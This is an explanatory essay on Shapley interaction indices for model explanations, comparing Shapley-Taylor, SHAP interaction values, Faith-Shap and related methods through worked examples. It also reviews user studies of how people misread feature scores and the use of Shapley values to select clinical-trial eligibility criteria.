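When single-feature scores can't represent an interaction, one remedy is an interaction index, which also scores every group of features up to a chosen size. Most reports stop at pairs, which gives 10 single scores and 45 pair scores for ten features. In the indices below, all the scores still sum to the prediction minus the reference value.

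With two features, the pair is the largest possible group, so no interaction has to be divided. The scores are the main effects and the pure interaction term. AND, OR and the average have the same Shapley values, but their pair scores are 1, −1 and 0, respectively.

*What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, part of the documentation for the software package shapiq, gives an example using California house prices. A model values a house near San Francisco at $454,000, and the Shapley values of longitude and latitude are both positive. When pairs of features are also scored, latitude's own score drops almost to zero and its contribution appears in the score for the pair. This makes sense because latitude alone does not locate a house.

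A pair score still has to be read together with the single scores. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, points out that OR with both inputs active and AND with one input inactive have the same pair value. If the four possible inputs are equally common, the scores are:

| | OR at (1, 1) | AND at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| first feature | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| second feature | 1/4 | −1/4 |
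| pair | −1/4 | −1/4 |

In OR, the second feature makes the first unnecessary, while in AND the second feature is 0 and blocks the first. Only the second feature's own score distinguishes the two cases. Oh proposes labels such as "redundant" and "gated", assigned by checking what the remaining features do when one feature is removed. In tests on known functions, pair values alone never separated the two situations, while the labels were right about 75% of the time. The same rules worked about as well on Shapley interaction values combined with the attributions of the remaining features, so these scores already contained the information needed to assign the labels.

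### A product of three features

The function $x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, outputs 1, all of which comes from one pure interaction among three features. An interaction index that stops at pairs has no entry for this interaction, so it must divide the 1 among the pairs and single features.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, do this by adding the features in random order. A single feature scores its main effect. For a pair $i, j$, they take the set $T$ of features that come before both members and compute

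$$\delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

The pair's score is the average of $\delta_{ij}(T)$ over all orders. For the product, $\delta_{ij}(T)$ is 1 if $T$ contains the third feature and 0 if it doesn't. The third feature comes before the other two in one third of the orders, so each pair scores 1/3. Each single feature scores 0, because no feature changes the output on its own.

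SHAP interaction values, which *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced, average the same quantity with different weights. They treat the pair as one unit that enters either before or after the third feature. It enters after in half of the orders, so the pair scores 1/2. The method writes this as two entries of 1/4, one for each member. The formula in *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations* (2021) confirms the entry:

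$$\phi_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{2\,(d-1)!}\,\delta_{ij}(S) = \frac{1!\;0!}{2 \cdot 2!} = \frac14$$

A feature's main effect, as *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) defines it, is its Shapley value minus its entries for pairs. For each feature of the product this is

$$\tfrac13 - \tfrac14 - \tfrac14 = -\tfrac16$$

Both sets of scores are complete. The Shapley-Taylor scores sum to 3 × 1/3 = 1, and the SHAP scores sum to 3 × 1/2 − 3 × 1/6 = 1.

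The −1/6 for each single feature corrects for overcounting. No feature lowers the output, whatever order the features are added in. Each of the three pairs gets half of the same interaction, which makes 3/2 in total. The scores have to sum to 1, so the single features together get −1/2. The overcounting grows with the number of features in the product. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that the pairs in a product of $n$ features get $n/2$ in total. For ten features that is 5, so each single feature gets −0.4.

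They also consider $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c\,x_1x_2x_3$, where each feature has a main effect of 1. Their paper prints $1 - c/3$ as the SHAP main effect, but its own definition gives

$$1 + \tfrac{c}{3} - \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{c}{2} + \tfrac{c}{2}\right) = 1 - \tfrac{c}{6}$$

So the sign turns negative when $c$ is above 6, not above 3. The objection still holds, because with $c = 12$ every feature raises the output by 1 on its own but has a reported main effect of −1.

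### The old ambiguity, one level up

Shapley-Taylor avoids the negative main effects, but it has trouble of its own. Compare the product with a majority rule that outputs 1 if at least two of three features are present, and with the plain average of the three:

| | all three | at least two | average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ with one feature | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| $v$ with two features | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
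| $v$ with three features | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor, each single feature | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Shapley-Taylor, each pair | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| SHAP main effect, each feature | −1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| SHAP interaction, each pair | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Shapley-Taylor gives the same scores to "all three" and "at least two". SHAP interaction values differ between those two rules, but they are the same for "at least two" as for an average, which has no interactions.

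Dhamdhere and colleagues argue against the index behind SHAP's values because it gives pairs of features a score of zero under the majority rule, which they find unexpected. Two features have an interaction of +1 when the third is absent, since together they reach the majority. When the third is present, the interaction is −1, because either one is then enough. SHAP's index weights the two cases equally, so they cancel to zero. Shapley-Taylor weights the first by 2/3 and the second by 1/3, which leaves a score of 1/3.

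Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) point out in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that, across SHAP's family of indices, different functions can share the same scores unless the index covers groups of features of every size.

### What each index is for

Shapley-Taylor follows from the usual Shapley axioms plus one called interaction distribution, which requires that an interaction among many features never affect the scores of groups below the largest reported size. Scores for groups below that size are therefore pure interaction terms, and scores for groups of that size absorb whatever is left.

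*Faith-Shap* uses the scores to predict $v$. The prediction for any set $S$ is the sum of the scores of all the reported groups inside $S$. *Faith-Shap* chooses the scores that minimise a weighted sum of squared errors, while matching $v$ exactly for the empty and the full set. On the product of three features, this gives −1/6 for each feature and 1/2 for each pair, the same as SHAP's values. The predicted output is then −1/6 for a single feature and 2 × (−1/6) + 1/2 = 1/6 for a pair, while the true outputs are 0. The squared errors sum to 1/6. With the Shapley-Taylor scores, the predictions for single features are exact, but every pair is off by 1/3, and the squared errors sum to 1/3.

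So the negative main effects improve the fit, at least by that measure. The total insertion error of You and colleagues adds up absolute errors. By this measure, the two sets of scores tie at 1, and no scores for single features and pairs can do better on this product. For products of four features, Faith-Shap and SHAP's values diverge. Faith-Shap gives pairs 3/10 and single features −1/5, while SHAP gives them 1/3 and −1/4.

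*Faith-Shap* argues against Shapley-Taylor using the example of an 11-person team. Each person adds 1 unit of output, nobody can do the task alone, and every pair loses 0.2 on average because the two may not cooperate. A team of five produces 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 3. The full team produces 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0, and one person alone also produces 0. Shapley-Taylor uses only these two outputs here, and scores every person and every pair at 0. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, which predicts 2.84 for a team of five. SHAP's values are 0.5 and −0.1, which predict 1.5. But Faith-Shap also predicts 0.95 for one person working alone, while Shapley-Taylor correctly predicts 0.

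SHAP interaction values belong to a family that Bordt and von Luxburg call $n$-Shapley values. At $n = 1$ these are ordinary Shapley values, at $n = 2$ they are SHAP interaction values, and at $n = d$ they are the full list of pure interaction terms. The family builds on a recursive rule that defines the interaction of two features as the change in one feature's Shapley value when the other goes from always absent to always present. In the product, $x_1$ has a Shapley value of 0 if $x_2$ is always absent. If $x_2$ is always present, $x_1$ and $x_3$ share the output and $x_1$ has a value of 1/2, so the pair's score is 1/2.

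*Faith-Shap* calls both the recursive rule and interaction distribution less natural than the original axioms. They may be, but minimising squared error is also a choice, and the scores depend on how the errors are weighted. Weighting every set of features equally and no longer requiring an exact match on the empty and full sets gives the Faith-Banzhaf index, whose single and pair scores for the product sum to 3/4 instead of 1.

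All three indices satisfy completeness, and all three give the ordinary Shapley values if we split each pair's score equally between its members, so we can't use either property to decide which index is right. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude that the choice has to depend on the goal, and the examples support this. Shapley-Taylor suits someone who wants to know what a feature does alone, and Faith-Shap suits someone who wants to predict the output for other subsets.

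The choice of index doesn't matter if the model has no interactions among more than $n$ features. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that all three indices of order $n$ then give the pure interaction terms, both for the interventional value function and, if the features are independent, for the conditional one. If two of the indices disagree on the same $v$, some interaction must therefore involve more features than the groups in the report.

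### When the main effects leak

The three-way product is a problem because its group of three features has no entry. Integrated Hessians, a pairwise version of integrated gradients, mixes main effects with interactions even when every group has an entry.

The method applies integrated gradients twice. For $x_1x_2$ with a baseline of zeros, the first pass gives each feature $x_1x_2/2$. The second pass treats the first feature's score as a function in its own right and divides it again, so $x_1x_2/4$ goes to the first feature and $x_1x_2/4$ to the second. The same happens to the second feature's score. Each feature therefore gets a quarter of the product as its main effect, and the pair gets the remaining half. The formula that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give for the pair agrees:

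$$2x_1x_2\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 st\;ds\,dt = \tfrac12\,x_1x_2$$

But neither feature has any effect alone, so both main effects should be 0.

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, trace the leak to the second pass, which varies both features at once. Their remedy holds a feature at its actual value and asks how its score changes as the other features come in. The feature's score with all the others at baseline counts as its individual effect, and the Shapley value divides the rest among the others. For their example $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$, the results at (1, 1) are:

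| | first alone | second alone | pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| pure interaction terms | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.11 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Shapley value applied twice | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| their method with integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Integrated Hessians makes the second feature appear to have as large an effect alone as the pair has together. Baniecki and colleagues report a similar problem in a small transformer that adds integers, where Integrated Hessians assigned an effect to the minus sign alone, although a minus sign has no effect without a number after it.

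Their method stops this leak, but it doesn't create an entry for triples. They prove that the Shapley version, summed over both directions of a pair, equals Shapley-Taylor, so it still splits the three-way product into 1/3 per pair. The method also has the faults of whatever attribution it decomposes. With gradient times input, its scores for $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$ at (1, 1) sum to 4, although the output is 2.

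### Scoring whole groups

Another option is to leave interactions undivided, as Sivill and Flach do with Shapley Sets. Their method groups the features so that features in different groups don't interact. Each group gets a single score, the value of $v$ when only that group is present minus the reference value. For $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), $x_1$ scores 1 and the group of $x_2$ and $x_3$ scores 2.

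To find the groups, the algorithm takes one feature and tests it against all the rest together. If

$$|v(X_i \cup X_j) - v(X_i) - v(X_j)|$$

exceeds a threshold, with $v$ measured from the reference value, the two sets interact. The algorithm then halves the second set and repeats the test until it has found the individual features responsible. The number of steps grows as $d \log d$, far more slowly than $2^d$. The tests use randomly sampled inputs, so they can miss an interaction that appears only in rare cases.

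Under the conditional value function, the method groups a feature with its exact copy, so adding the copy doesn't change the group's score or reduce the credit given to anything else.

A limitation is that groups can't overlap. In $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$, the first and third features never appear in the same term, but both interact with the second, so all three become one group with a score of 2 at (1, 1, 1). A chain of such products, $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + \dots + x_{d-1}x_d$, merges every feature into one group, and the explanation is then only the prediction minus the reference value. The scores for overlapping groups from You and colleagues would keep the terms of this chain separate. Neural networks are likely to cause the same problem, because they tend to learn small interactions among most of their features. A higher threshold would ignore these interactions, but the group scores would no longer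 sum exactly to the prediction.

A group's score also doesn't show the separate effects within the group. For $2a + 3b + 4ab$, the score is 9, which combines the main effects of 2 and 3 with the interaction of 4. AND and OR each become one group with a score of 1, so Shapley Sets can't distinguish the two rules, though pair scores easily can.

### The length of the list

The complete list of pure interaction terms loses nothing, but it has $2^d$ entries, or 1,024 for ten features.

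For ten features, stopping at pairs shortens the list to 56 entries. By the dimension count used earlier for single scores, $v$ can still change in 968 independent directions without changing any score, compared with 1,013 for single scores. Pair scores recover far more than this count suggests if the model mostly combines features in pairs, as the bicycle-rental network of Tan and colleagues seems to, but they may recover almost nothing about a model built from larger groups.

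Another option is to list the pure terms up to pairs and report the sum of everything else as a single remainder. The product of three features would then have six zeros and a remainder of 1, and the majority rule would have 1 for each pair and a remainder of −2. This keeps larger interactions out of the smaller terms, but with more than three features the remainder combines many terms, which can cancel each other.

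A long list of interaction scores is also hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard functions, each a single interaction among a chosen number of features. With too few samples, the estimates showed spurious effects for smaller groups of features. Enough samples removed these effects for a three-way interaction. A seven-way interaction could be detected, but even a million samples didn't measure it precisely. Pair scores take fewer model evaluations to estimate, especially when computed as a regression. On short film reviews, *Faith-Shap* needed about 890 evaluations to reach a given accuracy, compared with about 2,800 for Shapley-Taylor and 4,000 for the Shapley interaction index.

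Researchers often shorten the list further by selecting some features first. For text, Dhamdhere and colleagues used integrated gradients to find influential words, then looked for interactions only among those. This risks missing interactions, because a word whose effects cancel can score near zero and be excluded. Oh ranks features by the average absolute size of their interactions with all the others, measured against many background samples, which makes it less likely that such a word is missed.

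The number of terms doesn't always show how hard a model is to explain. In Bordt and von Luxburg's comparison of classifiers, a nearest-neighbour model, which classifies a case using the most similar cases in its training data, had a very high degree of interaction. But its predictions are easy to explain without any scores, by showing the reader those similar cases.

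## How people read per-feature scores

A Shapley value can be correct and still lead its reader to a wrong conclusion. Three such conclusions are easy to draw:

| Conclusion | Case where it fails |
|---|---|
| A score of zero means that the feature has no influence. | In the admissions model $g + d - 2gd$, gender scores 0 for an applicant whose rejection depends on it. |
| A positive score means that raising the feature would help. | In $2 - (x-1)^2$, the feature scores 2 at $x = 1$, where any change lowers the output. |
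| Equal scores mean equal roles. | In $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), every feature scores 1, but raising $x_2$ adds twice as much as raising $x_1$. |

People can misread per-feature scores even when a model has no interactions. One example is $2 - (x-1)^2$, which has only one feature. Another is $10x_1 + x_2$. With a baseline of zeros, both of its features score 1 at (0.1, 1), although a unit increase in $x_1$ adds ten times as much to the output as a unit increase in $x_2$.

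All three conclusions are safe if the model has no interactions and every feature is either on or off, with off meaning a fixed baseline. Each score is then the amount that switching the feature on adds to the output, whether the other features are on or off. So an experiment on whether interactions mislead people would work best with on/off features. For example, it could show one group the identical scores for AND and OR, ask what the output would be with one feature off, and give a second group the pair scores as well.

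Two early user studies of SHAP, from 2019 and 2020, tested attributions in general, so they can't show how often interactions lead people to make these three mistakes.

### Data scientists and SHAP charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied whether data scientists could use explanation tools to find faults in data and models. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then built six of these problems into a task on census data about income, and watched eleven other data scientists work through it.

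Five of the eleven participants used SHAP to explain an ensemble of boosted trees. The other six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature and so has no interactions. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems and rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

For one planted problem, the researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38, which made predicted income spike at that age. Only four of the eleven participants showed any suspicion. One GAM user saw the spike and couldn't explain it, but decided it made sense because the chart showed it.

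Like zero scores, small scores can mislead people. The data recorded education twice, once as a category and once as a number. Kaur and colleagues point out that this can split its importance between the two, but only three participants noticed. Someone who trusted the small scores would underrate education, although here they come from shared information and not from an interaction.

The researchers followed this with a survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, of whom 97 saw SHAP charts and 100 saw GAM charts. They asked participants to describe what the score axis on each chart represented:

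| Description of the score axis | One prediction | One feature across many cases | Overall importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43% | 48.2% |
| wrong | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48% |

These percentages combine SHAP and GAM users, so they don't show how the SHAP users did on their own. People in the bottom row often thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels. This is a more basic mistake than misjudging an interaction, and a better way of dividing credit wouldn't fix it.

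SHAP users also did worse than GAM users on multiple-choice questions about the charts, felt less confident in their understanding and reported more mental effort. The GAM's lack of interactions may not be the reason. The two groups saw different charts as well as different models, and the questions were about things like which feature ranked third, which people could answer without knowing how any features combine.

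Kaur and colleagues showed about half of the participants charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they found the explanations about as reasonable as the other participants did. One SHAP user who saw rearranged names still came up with a story in which education, marriage and race explained a person's high income. Only 18.3% of all survey participants rated the model's readiness to deploy as low. People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and gave lower ratings, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis.

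Kumar and colleagues (2020) connect these results with Passi and Jackson's fieldwork in a corporate data science team. The team's project managers judged a model useful as soon as they saw that some of its highly weighted features matched their business intuitions. Checking a list of features this way may reveal that a model uses absurd ones, but it can't reveal that a model combines sensible features by the wrong rule, because AND and OR can produce the same list.

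### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested whether SHAP scores help people tell a classifier's true alarms from its false ones. They ran two experiments with 159 participants in total, most of them students.

In the first study, 102 undergraduates judged ten people whom a random forest had classified as high earners from five census features. They answered once with the feature values and the model's confidence, then again after seeing the SHAP scores. They were right 59% of the time before seeing the scores and 61% after. An equivalence test ruled out a difference of five percentage points or more, which is fairly good evidence that the scores had little effect on accuracy, at least with so few features.

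The second experiment had 57 participants, mainly graduate and PhD students who knew the basics of SHAP. The model used 13 features to predict whether pupils would pass mathematics, and each participant saw SHAP scores for only some of the pupils. Weerts and colleagues again found that the scores had no significant effect on accuracy or mental effort, but the estimate for accuracy was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

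The scores changed what people paid attention to. For one pupil, 2 of the 20 participants without SHAP scores mentioned absences, compared with 11 of the 29 who saw a large score for absences. Weerts and colleagues found shifts like this for five of the fourteen pupils, but no case in which people stopped considering a feature after seeing the scores.

That last result is the only one in either study that bears directly on zero scores. If readers generally took a small score to mean no influence, we would expect some of them to drop low-scoring features from their reasoning. The result is weak evidence, though, because the researchers looked closely only at words whose use differed by more than 20 percentage points between two small groups.

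After the first experiment, participants discussed their answers in groups and wrote reports. They tended to treat intuitive scores as support for the prediction and to adjust the model's confidence when the scores looked odd. One group found it counterintuitive that a positive capital gain had lowered the probability. The model may have made a mistake, but the negative score could also have been the feature's share of an interaction or a curved effect of capital gains alone, and the group could not tell which from one number.

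Weerts and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Štrumbelj and Kononenko in which attributions made people better at predicting a model's output. These results are compatible, because someone can understand a model well and still not know when it is wrong. Hidden interactions should do the most harm when people try to predict the output, because that requires knowing what the features do in new combinations.

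### Eligibility criteria in clinical trials

A use of Shapley values in medicine gives a clearer example of people acting on scores near zero. Liu, Rizzo and colleagues described the method, Trial Pathfinder, in a 2021 *Nature* paper on which patients cancer trials should admit. The features are the trial's eligibility criteria, each either applied or not.

*The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* describes how the method uses health records to imitate a completed trial under different combinations of criteria. The value function is the hazard ratio, which compares the death rate among treated patients with the rate in the comparison group. A ratio below 1 favors the treatment. The original method keeps only the criteria that make the treatment look better on average, which are those with negative scores.

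Bilodeau and colleagues criticize the paper by Liu and colleagues for taking scores near zero to mean no effect. Bilodeau's random-guessing theorem doesn't cover that paper's on/off criteria, because it assumes features that can take more than a few values. The objection has to rest on interactions, since without them a score of zero for an on/off criterion would mean no effect.

Suppose a trial has two criteria, A and B:

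| Criteria applied | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.80 |
| A only | 0.85 |
| B only | 0.75 |
| both | 0.70 |

Criterion A raises the ratio by 0.05 if it comes before B and lowers it by 0.05 if it comes after, so its score averages to 0. B scores −0.10. The rule keeps B and drops A. Dropping A raises the ratio from 0.70 to 0.75, so the treatment looks slightly less effective even though A scored 0.

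Estimating the hazard ratio again with only B applied would show the change. Liu and colleagues tested relaxed criteria in this way. According to *Content Summaries of Selected Best Papers for the IMIA Yearbook 2022* (2022), they used records of 61,094 patients with advanced lung cancer and found that relaxing the criteria changed the hazard ratios only slightly and could at least double the number of eligible patients. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* and *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* both report a change of 0.05, but in opposite directions.

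This is much better evidence than the scores alone, because it measures the effect of dropping the criteria together, including any interactions among them. But it doesn't show that each dropped criterion had no effect. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* cites a lung-cancer simulation, probably the same one, that found little variation in hazard ratios across combinations of criteria. If it is the same one, there were no large effects to cancel. Bilodeau and colleagues experimented on other kinds of data, so their results show that Liu's inference can fail, but not that effects cancelled in these trials.

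### Later uses of the method

Other researchers have interpreted near-zero scores the same way. *Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria* (2024), a Sanofi-funded study, applied the method to nine trials of multiple myeloma treatments and says that a score close to 0 suggests no significant effect. As safeguards, the researchers resampled the data 1,000 times to see how much the scores varied, and considered dropping a criterion only if it excluded at least 5% of patients.

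They also re-estimated the hazard ratios after dropping criteria. In one of their two databases, the ratio fell in eight of the nine trials and stayed the same in the other, so there was no sign of harm from cancellation. But a fall was to be expected, because the rule removes criteria with positive scores and the researchers used the same records for the scores and the check. The imitation trials were also often poor copies. One real trial had a hazard ratio of 0.39, while its copy had 1.08 under the original criteria. The paper suggests that assessing groups of criteria together might better capture how they affect each other.

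The same paper also gets the meaning of a negative score backwards. It says that removing a criterion with a negative score would lower the hazard ratio and so worsen efficacy. In fact, removing it would raise the ratio on average, and a lower ratio means the treatment works better. The study's actual rule, which keeps criteria with clearly negative scores, is correct.

Makgoeng, Gamalo and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven trial design*, used a modified version at Pfizer to study dupilumab, a drug for asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They too take values near zero to suggest no significant effect. Their outcome is the rate of flare-ups on the drug divided by the rate on standard treatment, so lower ratios again favor the drug:

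| | COPD | asthma |
|---|---|---|
| original trial | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| health records, no trial criteria | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| health records, all criteria they could imitate | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| health records, only criteria with negative scores | 0.35 | 0.43 |

The selected criteria would admit far more patients (118,739 instead of 4,333 for COPD). The COPD ratio is 55% lower than in the original trial and 31% lower than with all the criteria applied. The asthma ratio is 20% and 10% lower. These figures contradict Makgoeng and colleagues' statement that the ratios changed by less than 10% from the original trials. The COPD estimate with all criteria has a wide confidence interval, from 0.24 to 0.79, so some of the 31% difference could be chance.

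The dropped criteria could simply have had positive scores, so the change isn't evidence of cancellation either. The paper charts the individual scores, which allow a partial test. If the COPD criteria didn't interact, the scores of the nine that remained would sum to 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30, and the scores of the twenty dropped would sum to 0.16. If the actual sums differ from these by more than sampling error can explain, the criteria interact. Matching sums wouldn't rule out interactions, which could still cancel within either group.
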